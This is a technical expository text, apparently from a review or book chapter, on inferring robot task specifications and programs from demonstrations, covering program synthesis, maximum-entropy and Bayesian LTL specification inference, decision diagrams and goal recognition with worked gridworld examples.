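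A sketch fixes the program's structure in advance. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) lists sketches, along with hand-designed languages and language models, as ways to make program search tractable. If someone supplies the drying program but leaves its four moves and its final test blank, only 4⁴ · 5 = 1,280 programs remain.

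A library stores recurring code under names so that it can be reused. If the learner saves "repeat left until yellow" as a single action, the number of programs up to depth 3 rises from 382,290 to 679,063. But a program that uses this loop at its deepest point becomes one level shallower, so the learner can find it without searching another level, which would have multiplied the count by more than two million. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, built such libraries automatically. It alternated between solving tasks and extracting common fragments from the solutions, and it trained a neural network to predict which fragments would be useful for a new task.

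The learner tries candidate programs in order of probability, most probable first. A probabilistic grammar assigns a probability to each choice made in building a program, and the program's probability is the product of these. In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019) set the probabilities by hand for small programs that inspect a grid. In a game with four kinds of cell, "the chosen cell is empty" has probability 1/32, "the cell to its right is empty" about 1/260, and "the cell two to its right is empty" about 1/26,000. The learner therefore checks nearby cells long before distant ones.

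### Game strategies from a few demonstrations

Silver and colleagues call these small programs feature detectors. Each one returns yes or no for a state and a proposed action. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, combines detectors with "and", "or" and "not", and the agent picks at random among the actions that satisfy the combination.

The learner adds detectors one at a time, in order of probability, and combines them with a standard decision-tree learner, so it never enumerates whole policies. Demonstrated actions serve as positive examples, and all other actions available in the same states serve as negative ones. Some of these negative labels are wrong, since a robot with two equally short routes can take only one of them. The learner scores each policy by its prior and likelihood, keeps the best 25, and chooses actions by a vote among them.

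Searching over detectors is much faster than searching over whole policies, even for Nim, a game in which players remove matchsticks from two piles. A winning policy needs six detectors. There are 108 detectors of the relevant depth, and they combine into more than 13.5 billion policies. The learner found a winning policy after trying fewer than 100 detectors, which took about a second on a laptop. A search over whole policies had not found one after six hours.

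Silver and colleagues tested six grid games, each with nine new positions. In every game, five or fewer demonstrations could be enough to learn a policy that won all nine. Convolutional neural networks fitted the demonstrations well but mostly failed on new positions. The detectors alone don't explain the difference, because a neural network that received 10,000 of them as input still won nothing in two of the games.

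These policies depend only on the current grid and the proposed action, so they have no memory. They could follow the drying rule only if the grid showed whether the robot was wet.

### Household chores with loops and branches

Patton, Rahmani and colleagues (2023), in *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks*, infer longer programs with a tool called PROLEX. In their running example, a hotel worker shows a robot how to collect dirty sheets. The first room has one dirty and one clean sheet, and the second has two dirty ones. The worker goes to each room, opens the bin, puts in the dirty sheets and closes the bin, which takes 12 actions. PROLEX turns this recording into a program in three steps:

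1. It replaces each object with its type, so that "grab sheet 1" and "grab sheet 3" both become "grab sheet".
2. It looks for short regular expressions that match the resulting sequence. A regular expression is a pattern that can contain repeated and optional parts. PROLEX turns repetition into a loop and an optional part into an "if", which gives a sketch.
3. It fills the holes in the sketch. A small language model, BERT, ranks the options, so that PROLEX tries "if the sheet is dirty" before "if the sheet is white".

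Partial evaluation removes many sketches early. Suppose a sketch loops over all the sheets in each room but contains no "if". Whatever goes into its holes, the program will grab at least four sheets. The worker grabbed three, so PROLEX discards the sketch without filling it in.

Patton and colleagues tested PROLEX on 40 chores in three simulated homes with 140 to 1,109 objects. Given one demonstration and a two-minute limit, it found a program that reproduced the demonstration in 80 per cent of the 120 cases. The program was equivalent to the intended one in 81 per cent of those successes, or about 65 per cent of all cases.

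CVC5, a general-purpose solver, solved 25 per cent of the tasks in the simplest home, against 88 per cent for PROLEX, even though CVC5 received the correct sketch and only had to reach the right final state. GPT-3.5 solved none when its prompt included the full description of the home, but it is an old model, so this is weak evidence of what current ones can do. PROLEX solved no tasks without the sketches. The share it solved fell by 19 percentage points without the pruning and by 8 without the language model.

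Patton and colleagues produced the demonstrations by running the intended programs, which made them unusually clean. PROLEX predicts the whole trace from the starting state and requires an exact match, so it cannot treat a gust of wind as an accident. Some of its wrong answers came from uninformative demonstrations. A recording made in a home with only one object of some type gives no evidence for a loop, and one in which every sheet is dirty gives no evidence for an "if", just as a robot that never falls into the water gives no evidence for a branch on "wet".

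### Language models as proposers

PROLEX uses its language model only to decide what to try first. Its pruning never discards a partial program that could still match the demonstrations, so given enough time, it finds a matching program whenever one exists within its size limits. More recent methods test complete programs written by a language model and don't have this guarantee.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) infers programs from behaviour with a method called ROTE. A language model reads a recording of an agent and writes many short Python programs that might have produced it. Each program predicts one action per step. ROTE assumes that the agent takes the predicted action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks another at random. With six actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's likelihood by 0.9 and a wrong one multiplies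 it by 0.02. Two extra mistakes therefore make a program 45² = 2,025 times less likely. ROTE can replace unlikely programs with new ones, and it predicts the next action by a weighted vote among the programs.

The first tests took place in a gridworld with coloured blocks, where agents followed one of ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling the walls or carrying a green block to a corner. Ten people then acted out the same scripts. A third test used Partnr, a simulator of household robots. Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a language model that predicted actions directly and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then infers which ones fit. These are the best results for each method across three small language models:

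| Prediction | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People, next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household robot, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Random guessing among the six gridworld actions would be right about 17 per cent of the time, so neither rival did better than chance at predicting people. ROTE also beat a neural network trained to imitate the agents. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of 25 human predictors, but that is only weak evidence that the two are equally good. The largest language model had 16 billion parameters, so stronger models might well propose better programs.

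A language model can propose a 30-line program that enumeration would never reach. But if none of its proposals fits, a short program that fits may still exist. Suppose each draw has a 1 per cent chance of producing a program that tracks whether the robot is wet. Then 100 independent draws will all miss it 37 per cent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, they will all miss it 90 per cent of the time, and the true chance is unknown. By contrast, a SAT solver that shows no three-state automaton fits has proved that at least four states are needed.

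The probabilities can also mislead. ROTE's weights cover only the sampled programs and add up to one, so the best of a poor set can look almost certain. Chan and Cotterell say the ideal version of their method goes wrong exactly when a wrong behaviour has a higher prior than the right one and agrees with every example so far. In practice, their method also weighs only programs sampled from a language model, and they found that the model's poorly calibrated probabilities limited accuracy. Even so, on CodeARC, a benchmark where the learner asks for a hidden program's output on inputs it chooses, their method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model working alone.

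### A policy or a goal?

The drying program at the start of this section describes a policy of walking left when dry and down when wet. On the original map, it predicts the robot's moves as well as the drying-rule automaton could. If all the recharge tiles are moved to the right edge, the program still sends the robot left until it reaches the wall, where it stays. The automaton contains no directions, so it still separates success from failure on the new map, and a planner can use it to find a new route.

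The same distinction matters for interpreting ROTE, which predicts actions without inferring goals. From 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour, it predicted the agent's next ten moves on a different map more accurately than competing methods did, though less accurately than on the original map. Many of the scripts were routines such as "patrol counterclockwise", where the policy stays the same when the map changes. People outperformed ROTE at predicting some goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A policy is the better explanation for an agent that actually follows a routine, and looking for a goal could mislead the observer.

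A program can also specify a goal. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a reward function in Python that gives higher values to states in expert demonstrations than to states visited by a randomly acting agent. The model then revises the code using examples of states it scored badly, and *GRACE* keeps the best versions for the next round. An agent then learns by trial and error to maximise the reward from the best function.

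Sapora and colleagues tested this on BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with randomly generated layouts. They compared GRACE with GAIL, which learns a reward as a neural network, and with an agent trained on the true reward. GRACE had 8 demonstrations per task and GAIL had 2,000. These are some of the success rates:

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
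| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

Because the layouts vary, a reward tied to the exact positions in the demonstrations would have failed. But a reward that scored well on the recordings did not always produce a good agent. GRACE's rewards perfectly separated expert states from random ones on all 20 BabyAI tasks, including the matching-door task, where the agent succeeded less than half as often as with the true reward. More than one program can pass this test, because it only requires separating the two kinds of state. Some rewards also identify the right goal but give the agent too little guidance on how to reach it. Sapora and colleagues partly fixed this by asking the language model for rewards that rise steadily along the expert's path.

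The BabyAI test also relied on knowing that every demonstration succeeded, because Sapora and colleagues used only the final state of each one as a positive example. GRACE's rewards are Markovian, so they can't express the drying rule without a "wet" flag in the state.

Testing a policy takes much less computation than testing a goal, because the learner doesn't have to plan for each candidate. ROTE only has to run each program on the recorded states and count the wrong predictions.

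## How costly is it to score one candidate?

An automaton only accepts or rejects a finished trace. Unlike a policy, it doesn't predict actions. For every candidate, to calculate how probable each recorded move was, the learner has to work out what else the robot could have done and how well those alternatives would have turned out.

Memory makes the calculation expensive. Under the drying rule, the robot's best move depends on its history as well as its position. A learner that doesn't know which parts of the history matter can treat every history as a separate situation. These histories form a tree. At each step the robot picks one of 4 actions and the wind either blows or doesn't, so every history splits into 8. The number of leaves is

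(actions × outcomes)^horizon,

where the horizon is the number of steps in an episode. For 15 steps, this is 8¹⁵ = 2⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹³. At a billion leaves per second, the learner would need almost ten hours to score one candidate.

### Comparing the demonstrator with random moves

The model that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues proposed in 2018 scores each candidate φ without planning, using only two probabilities. The first, p, is the probability that the demonstrator fulfils φ, which the learner estimates from the share of demonstrations that fulfil it. The second, q, is the probability that an agent moving at random would fulfil φ.

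The model rests on the principle of maximum entropy, which here means choosing the distribution over traces that has the right success rate p and otherwise departs as little as possible from random behaviour. Since φ only separates accepted traces from rejected ones, the distribution has to rescale all accepted traces by one factor and all rejected traces by another. Random behaviour gives the accepted traces a total probability of q, and they need a total of p, so their factor is p/q. For the rejected traces, the total has to change from 1 − q to 1 − p. If r(ξ) is the probability of the trace ξ under random moves, then

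- Pr(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · p/q if φ accepts ξ;
- Pr(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if φ rejects ξ.

The factor r(ξ) is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in comparisons. A candidate scores well if the demonstrator fulfils it much more often than chance would. The formula alone would also give a high score to a candidate fulfilled much less often than chance, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule out any candidate with p below q.

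Suppose random moves achieve "recharge and avoid lava" in 10 per cent of episodes, and achieve it while obeying the drying rule in 5 per cent. Five successful demonstrations are then (1/0.1)⁵ = 100,000 times as likely as under random moves for the plain task, and 3.2 million times as likely with the drying rule. This favours the drying rule by 32 to 1. But the result would be the same if none of the five robots had touched water, because the formula depends only on whether φ accepts a trace. Among candidates that accept the same demonstrations, the narrowest always scores highest unless the prior or the candidate class prevents it. (The same property allows a learner to skip many candidates that others imply.)

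Computing q exactly is #P-complete in general. #P is the class of problems that involve counting how many solutions exist, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any NP problem. Simulation can estimate q, but it needs many more episodes when random moves rarely succeed. Estimating q to within about 10 per cent takes 10,000 episodes if random moves succeed once in a hundred episodes, and 100 million if they succeed once in a million. In the 2018 experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used simulation for a rough value and then counted exactly with a compressed diagram of the kind described below. Each exact count took 0.4 seconds on average. The search needed 172 exact counts for 930 candidates and finished in about 95 seconds.

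*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) applies a similar test to the way people arrange objects. The method finds rules that hold in every demonstrated arrangement, then checks how often each rule also holds in arrangements generated without the person's specification. If a rule usually holds in those too, it is weak evidence of what the person intended.

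### An agent that cannot count on luck

The 2018 formula rescales whole traces, which include the wind as well as the robot's choices. The model can therefore attribute a robot's success partly to unusually favourable wind.

For example, suppose a short path beside the lava succeeds half the time and a longer path succeeds three-quarters of the time. A robot that chooses at random succeeds in 62.5 per cent of episodes. If the demonstrator succeeds in 70 per cent, the formula gives these probabilities:

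| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Short path | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Long path | 0.42 | 0.10 |

According to this table, the robot takes the long path only 52 per cent of the time, and the short path succeeds on 58 per cent of attempts instead of 50. But the robot can't change a path's chance of success, so to succeed 70 per cent of the time, it has to take the long path 80 per cent of the time.

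Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia therefore consider the 2018 model suitable only for deterministic worlds or for agents that carry out a fixed series of moves without reacting to events. The deterministic case is the safer one, because the formula misjudges the robot above even though it makes a single choice in advance. They replaced the model with one based on maximum causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. The new model keeps the agent's choices as random as the success rate allows, while leaving the wind at its true probabilities. According to the 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the two principles coincide when the world is deterministic, and the causal version is almost identical to a model that economists use to infer preferences from people's choices.

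The model assigns a value V to every history h, and a value Q to every action a that the agent could take after it:

- if h is a complete trace, V(h) = θ if φ accepts it and 0 if φ rejects it;
- Q(h, a) is the average of V over the histories that could follow, weighted by their probabilities;
- if h is incomplete, V(h) = ln Σₐ e^(Q(h, a));
- the agent picks action a with probability e^(Q(h, a) − V(h)).

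These are the soft Bellman equations. If V took the largest Q instead of the logarithm of the sum, they would describe a perfect planner. The learner solves them backwards from the end of the episode. Because Q averages over everything the wind might do next, the agent's choice cannot depend on what the wind actually does later.

The number θ measures how rational the agent is. At θ = 0 the agent moves at random, and as θ grows its behaviour approaches the best possible. In the example, Q is θ/2 for the short path and 3θ/4 for the long one, so the odds in favour of the long path are e^(θ/4) to 1. A success rate of 70 per cent requires odds of 4 to 1, so θ = 4 ln 4, or about 5.5.

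In a real task the learner has to find θ by trial. A higher θ always raises the success rate, so the learner can use bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. Starting with the range 0 to 16, it would try 8 (a success rate of 72 per cent), then 4 (68 per cent), then 6 (70.4 per cent), and so on. Ten trials narrow the range by a factor of about a thousand, but each trial requires solving the equations for the whole tree. The learner need not choose a scale for the reward, because matching the success rate leads to the same policy for almost any two reward values.

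The causal model also makes better use of failures. The 2018 formula multiplies the probability of every failed trace by the same factor, (1 − p)/(1 − q), whatever the robot was attempting. The causal model multiplies the probabilities of the moves the robot chose, so a sensible attempt still counts in favour of the task even if it fails. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested both models on the robot that tried to go around the red tiles but was blown off course, with the expected success rate set to 0.9. The 2018 model ranked the true task, "reach yellow and avoid red", last, below random moves. The causal model made the failed run more than three times as likely under the true task as under either half of the task or under random moves.

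### Compressing the tree

Much of the tree is repetition. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia remove it by storing the tree as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph for a true/false function. Two rules shrink the tree without changing any verdict:

- if every branch of a decision leads to an identical subtree, remove the decision;
- if identical subtrees occur in several places, store only one.

Once the robot touches lava, for example, no later move can change the verdict, so the diagram replaces the rest of the episode with a single "failed" leaf. If two histories bring a wet robot to the same cell at the same step, they have the same possible continuations, so the diagram stores those continuations only once.

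The soft Bellman equations need a correction for skipped decisions. If all four actions lead to the same value α, the equations give ln(4e^α) = α + ln 4. The program therefore adds ln 4, about 1.39, for each decision it skips. A skipped gust needs no correction, because averaging equal values doesn't change them.

Each node of the diagram tests one bit. Two bits encode the four actions, and five more encode the wind as coin flips. The wind blows only if all five flips come up heads, which has probability 1/32. Each step therefore takes 7 bits, and a 15-step episode takes 105.

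The program makes small diagrams for the robot's movements and the parts of the specification, then combines them instead of building the full tree. Joining two diagrams of n and m nodes with "and" or "or" produces a diagram with at most nm nodes. To locate a demonstration in the finished diagram, the program uses a SAT solver to find coin flips that would have produced each recorded move, which is usually easy.

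If T is the horizon, c the number of coin flips per step, and |A|, |S| and |S_φ| the numbers of actions, cells and automaton states, the diagram has at most

T · (log₂|A| + c) · 2^c · |A| · |S| · |S_φ|

nodes. The part before 2^c is the number of bits, and the rest limits how many different situations the diagram has to distinguish at each bit. For 15 steps, 5 coin flips, 4 actions, 64 cells and the four-state automaton, the bound is 105 × 32,768, or about 3.4 million. This is about ten million times smaller than the number of leaves in the tree. Doubling the horizon to 30 steps only doubles the bound, but it raises the number of leaves to 2⁹⁰, about 10²⁷.

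Comparing the diagram with the tree overstates the saving. As Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out, a learner that already has the candidate's automaton can combine it with the grid and solve the equations for every combination of time step, cell, automaton state and action. Here there are 15 × 64 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 combinations, far fewer than the bound allows. The exponential cost therefore arises only if the learner ignores the automaton and treats every history separately. The diagram is most useful when the candidate is a formula and nobody has built its automaton. The diagram can also skip steps and exploit symmetries, which the list of combinations does not, so in practice it is often much smaller than both the bound and the list.

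### Eight candidates and six demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the method on an 8x8 grid with a limit of ten steps, where the robot slips to the left with probability 1/32. They had six unlabelled demonstrations of the full gridworld task. One of them fails because repeated slips leave the robot no time to dry off. The last column gives the natural logarithm of the likelihood, relative to random moves:

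| Candidate | Nodes | Time to build | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 1 | 0.5 s | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | 1.5 s | −22 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 1.2 s | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | 1.6 s | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 1.9 s | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | 1.5 s | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 2.0 s | 15 |
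| All three requirements | 577 | 1.6 s | 27 |

The full task scores highest despite the failed demonstration. The recordings are about 160,000 (e¹²) times as likely under it as under the runner-up. The full task's diagram has 577 nodes, compared with 10,240 combinations for a four-state automaton over ten steps.

A learner also can't test the requirements one at a time and keep the good ones, because the three requirements score −22, 5 and −10 separately, a total of −27, but score +27 together.

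This test is small, with one map and eight hand-picked candidates, all built from parts of the right answer. The build times also make exhaustive search impractical. At 1.6 seconds each, building diagrams for all 69 billion four-state tables would take about 3,500 years, and still more than three years with a program a thousand times faster.

### Larger worlds and learned planners

The method requires a model of how the world responds to every action, and the world must have a manageable number of states. A second robot on the grid would raise the number of joint positions from 64 to 4,096. The automaton can also become large. Combining ten requirements with three states each may take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, which would raise the bound from 3.4 million nodes to about 51 billion.

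When exact planning is impossible, a learner can compare the demonstration with a limited number of alternatives. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) does this for robot tasks in which each candidate explanation is a program. Its planner considers plans extracted from the demonstration and other plans that would have completed the same task, and samples movements for each, because it can't list every possible plan or every continuous movement that would carry one out. The accuracy of the likelihood depends on whether this set includes the alternatives that matter. For instance, if the planner never proposed the shortcut from the water to the recharge tile, the detour would no longer look surprising.

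A trained neural network can also replace the planner. Researchers already do this in goal recognition, where an observer picks the agent's goal from a list. Planning-based methods compute an optimal plan for each goal and compare it with the observed actions (*WoRD*, 2026). *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) uses learned policies instead, and reports better results in continuous worlds with much less computation and memory. *GRAIL* (2026) trains one policy per goal from demonstrations of that goal, then scores a new trace against all of them.

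Training a policy for each candidate works for a short, fixed list, but a specification search may have to consider billions of candidates. The method in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) can learn an automaton task in a continuous world, but the resulting policy works for only that task, so each new candidate would require new training. A similar problem affects classifiers that map traces directly to goals, which *WoRD* describes as brittle when the set of goals changes.

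A single policy could cover all the candidates if it received the automaton as an input. In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) built such a policy for a 7x7 grid with 12 letters. One neural network turns the automaton into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another uses the embedding and the current state of the grid to choose a move. After each step, the program updates the automaton so that it describes only what remains to be done. The researchers first trained the embedding network on random automata with up to ten states, then taught the agent to move around the grid. The agent fulfilled over 95 per cent of the tasks drawn from its training distribution and more than 90 per cent of some longer tasks, with up to ten letters to visit in order. Without the first stage of training,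 it barely learned.

A follow-up, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025), proves that fully successful training gives two automata the same embedding exactly when they represent the same task. In tests, the network distinguished different tasks even for automata with 11 to 20 states, larger than any it had trained on. The paper also proves that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for all automata up to a given size in a polynomial number of steps. But that number is polynomial in the number of automata as well as the number of cells, and the number of automata grows faster than exponentially with their size.

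Large automata are less of an obstacle if the program never builds them in full. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) builds an LTL formula's automaton one state at a time, as the agent reaches each state. Each state has formulas describing what the agent still has to do, and the policy uses these to choose its next move. A 15-step trace visits at most 16 states, even if the full automaton has 59,049.

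Scoring a 15-step demonstration with a policy of this kind would mean running the network 15 times and multiplying the probabilities of the recorded moves. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) already uses one trained policy to score guesses about which agents form a team and what each team's goal is, but the possible goals come from a finite list. Yalcinkaya's and Abate's groups built their policies for control and tested whether the agents completed their tasks. They did not test whether the action probabilities matched those of a fallible demonstrator.

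A policy that nearly always picks the same one of two equally short routes is as good for control as one that varies its choice, but it can distort inference. If it gives the other route a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, each demonstration that takes that route lowers the correct candidate's computed likelihood by a factor of 50.

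## How much is saved by restricting and ordering the candidates?

At a second or two per candidate, a learner can score a few thousand specifications in an afternoon, but not billions. It can score fewer by searching a much smaller class of candidates. It can also skip any candidate in that class that it can prove won't have the best score.

### Three patterns instead of a whole logic

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues restrict the class to formulas built from three LTL patterns. Every candidate is a conjunction of clauses of these kinds:

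- G c: condition c holds at every step, such as staying out of a danger zone;
- π → F w: if π holds, the agent eventually completes subtask w;
- π → (¬w₂ U w₁): if π holds, the agent doesn't complete w₂ before w₁.

The patterns come from a catalogue that Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published in 1999 for software verification. The user supplies the possible conditions and subtasks, along with the provisos π, so the learner only has to choose which clauses to include. For the plain gridworld task, it would choose G ¬red and F yellow.

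Suppose an agent must avoid five danger zones and visit four places in a fixed order. The specification has five avoidance clauses, four visit clauses and six ordering clauses, one for each pair of places. Written out in full, it has 76 nodes, whereas exhaustive enumeration of general formulas stalls at about 8 nodes. But if the learner knows that the places have some fixed order, the restricted class contains only 2⁵ · 2⁴ · 4! = 12,288 formulas.

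Shah and colleagues consider three restrictions on the order of the subtasks. They can form a single chain, several chains that don't constrain one another, or a forest, in which each subtask has at most one immediate predecessor but can have several successors. The numbers of possible orderings are:

| Subtasks | Single chain | Several chains | Forest | Any partial order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 73 | 125 | 219 |
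| 5 | 120 | 501 | 1,296 | 4,231 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 394,353 | 4,782,969 | 431,723,379 |

All three restrictions rule out specifications in which a plate must be placed after both a tablecloth and a mat, but the tablecloth and mat can be placed in either order, because the plate would then have two immediate predecessors.

A short random procedure generates the orderings and so defines the prior. To allow several chains, it shuffles the subtasks and cuts the sequence between each neighbouring pair with probability 0.3. Four subtasks therefore stay in one chain with probability 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, divided equally among the 24 possible orders. The procedure also includes each clause of the first two kinds with probability 0.8.

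Because such formulas are easy to generate, the learner can use Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method repeatedly makes a random change to the current formula and decides at random whether to keep it, with odds that make it visit probable formulas more often. Shah and colleagues take 10,000 samples however large the class is, which fixes the number of steps but doesn't guarantee that the sampler finds the best formula. With one condition and eight subtasks in several chains, the class has about 202 million formulas, so the sampler can visit at most one in 20,000.

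### Counting clauses

The likelihood can be computed without a model of the world. A formula with N clauses has 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, which Shah and colleagues treat as equally likely. Only one combination makes the whole formula true, so a demonstration that fulfils the formula contributes a factor of 2^N, and each extra clause it fulfils doubles the likelihood. They chose the penalty for violations so that one failed demonstration would cancel the contribution of four successful ones.

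This can produce rules that nobody intended. Suppose five robots happen to stay dry, and "never touch water" is one of the possible clauses. The five demonstrations favour that clause by 2⁵ = 32 to 1, and the prior favours including it by 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 128 to 1. The clause would get the same support if the map had almost no water, because the likelihood does not account for how easily a robot could satisfy it by chance.

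A simpler likelihood, which gave every satisfied formula the same value, did worse in the experiments. It favoured short, uninformative formulas that were true of all the demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues added labelled failures in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019). Since 2^N − 1 of the 2^N combinations violate a formula with N clauses, a negative example that the formula rejects contributes a factor of 2^N/(2^N − 1). This factor is 2 for one clause, 1.07 for four and almost exactly 1 for fifteen. Negative examples therefore help mainly by penalising formulas that accept them, and do little to offset the preference for extra clauses.

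### From dinner tables to air combat

In the simulated navigation task, the agent had to visit several places while avoiding five randomly placed threats. When three of five places had a fixed order, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable, with either the several-chains or the forest prior. When four places all had a fixed order, inference with the several-chains prior eventually recovered the exact formula, but inference with the forest prior still hadn't after 30 demonstrations. Inference took about 10 minutes with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

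Shah and colleagues also ran TempLogIn, an earlier program that searches a graph of formulas breadth first. With three clauses it finished in 33 minutes but found none of the intended temporal rules, and with five or more it didn't finish within 24 hours. TempLogIn's problem was harder, though, because it also had to infer the numerical conditions, which Shah and colleagues supplied to their own program in advance.

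In one test, six people set a dinner table with up to eight pieces, giving 71 demonstrations. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. With the several-chains prior, the true formula was among the top five for every sample size. With the forest prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula had an extra rule that the fork must go down before the spoon. People had followed this order in all but four demonstrations, perhaps only out of habit.

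The researchers measured success by the number of clauses that the true and inferred formulas share, divided by the number that occur in either. They report over 90 per cent similarity on both tasks. A formula with 15 correct clauses and an invented one scores 94 per cent by this measure, even if the invented clause forbids much of what the task allows.

The 2019 work also applied the method to simulated air-combat exercises with up to 36 aircraft. An expert judged whether each of 24 exercises had achieved three objectives: air superiority, destruction of a target, and friendly losses of no more than 25 per cent. On exercises held out from training, the several-chains version had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 for the three objectives. Four recurrent neural networks each scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48. They were a weak comparison because they had learned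 to always predict the most common outcome.

The formulas were easier to inspect than a network, and this exposed some of their mistakes. For example, the formula for limited losses also required the friendly side to shoot down 75 per cent of the enemy and release its weapons. Neither has anything to do with the objective, but both often happened in exercises that achieved it.

### Skipping candidates that others imply

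A restricted class can still contain too many candidates to score one by one. In 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduced the work by using the fact that some specifications imply others. One candidate implies another if the second accepts every trace that the first accepts. For example, "recharge and avoid lava" implies "avoid lava".

Their method relies on the likelihood from the previous section, which compares p, the share of demonstrations that fulfil a candidate, with q, the probability that random moves would fulfil it. Only q is slow to compute. For a given p, the score per demonstration is

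J(q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if q ≤ p, and 0 otherwise.

Below p, the slope of this function is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is negative. So if x < x′, then J(x) ≥ J(x′): the harder a task is to fulfil by chance, the higher its score. (The published lemma prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its proof establishes the correct direction.)

The theorem follows from this. If each candidate in a sequence implies the next and all accept the same demonstrations, they all have the same p. Moving along the sequence can only add accepted traces, so q can't fall and J can't rise. The first candidate, which is the strictest, therefore has the highest score.

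Five demonstrations that fulfil the full gridworld task also fulfil "recharge and avoid lava", "avoid lava" and "anything is allowed". With the earlier figures of 5 per cent for the full task and 10 per cent for the plain one, the scores are ln 20 = 3.0 and ln 10 = 2.3 respectively. The learner can compute q for the full task and skip the other three, because the theorem guarantees that they score no higher.

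If the whole class is a single chain of implications, binary search makes this very fast. The number of accepted demonstrations can only rise from the strict end of the chain to the permissive end, so all the candidates that accept exactly three demonstrations are next to one another. A binary search finds the strictest of them. With 1,000 candidates and five demonstrations, the learner needs six such searches of about ten steps each, and at most six values of q. For a chain A and a set of demonstrations X, the running time is proportional to at most

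|X| · (T_data · ln |A| + T_rand),

where T_data is the time to check a candidate against the demonstrations and T_rand is the time to compute q.

Most classes branch, since many candidates don't imply one another. "Never touch water" and "visit a brown tile" are an example. The learner can then represent the implications as a graph, with an arrow from each candidate to the next more permissive ones. It starts from the specification that accepts nothing and works outwards, breadth first. At each candidate, it does the following:

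1. It counts the demonstrations that the candidate accepts.
2. If one of the candidate's direct predecessors accepts just as many, it skips the candidate. The predecessor is at least as strict and accepts the same demonstrations, so it scores at least as well.
3. Otherwise, it computes q and keeps the candidate if its score is the best so far.

For a graph with V candidates and E arrows, this takes time proportional to at most

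E + T_data · V + T_rand · |B| · |X|,

where B is the largest set of candidates in which none implies another. The learner still visits every candidate and only saves on computing q. If no candidate implied any other, apart from the specifications that accept nothing and everything, it would save almost nothing.

### What a fivefold saving is worth

In the 2018 experiment, the class contained 930 ways to add one rule to "recharge and avoid lava". The rules used the past-tense operators H ("at every step so far"), P ("at least once so far") and S ("since"), where a S b holds if b has occurred and a has held ever since. One candidate was H(red → (¬brown S blue)), which allows the robot to enter lava only if the robot is wet.

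From five demonstrations, the search returned

H((yellow ∧ P blue) → (¬blue S brown)),

which is the drying rule. The grammar printed in the paper cannot produce this exact formula, because it doesn't allow P inside an implication. It does allow H((¬brown S blue) → ¬yellow), which means the same: a robot that hasn't dried off since touching water must not be on a recharge tile.

The search computed q for 172 of the 930 candidates, or about 18 per cent, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe as roughly a 5.5-fold improvement over brute force. At 0.4 seconds each, these computations took about 69 of the search's 95 seconds. Computing q for all 930 would have taken about 370 seconds.

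This saves a useful constant factor, but the class was already small enough to list in full. If the same proportion held for the 69 billion four-state automata, computing q would take about 160 years instead of 870. Allowing a fifth state would multiply the number of automata by 44,000.

The learner also needs the graph before it can start. The 930 candidates make about 432,000 pairs to compare, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used a SAT solver to find the implications. They acknowledge that this could be slow. But the comparisons can run in parallel, standard logical identities would have supplied most of the arrows, and the same graph works on any map with the same colours. A missing arrow only leads to an unnecessary computation of q.

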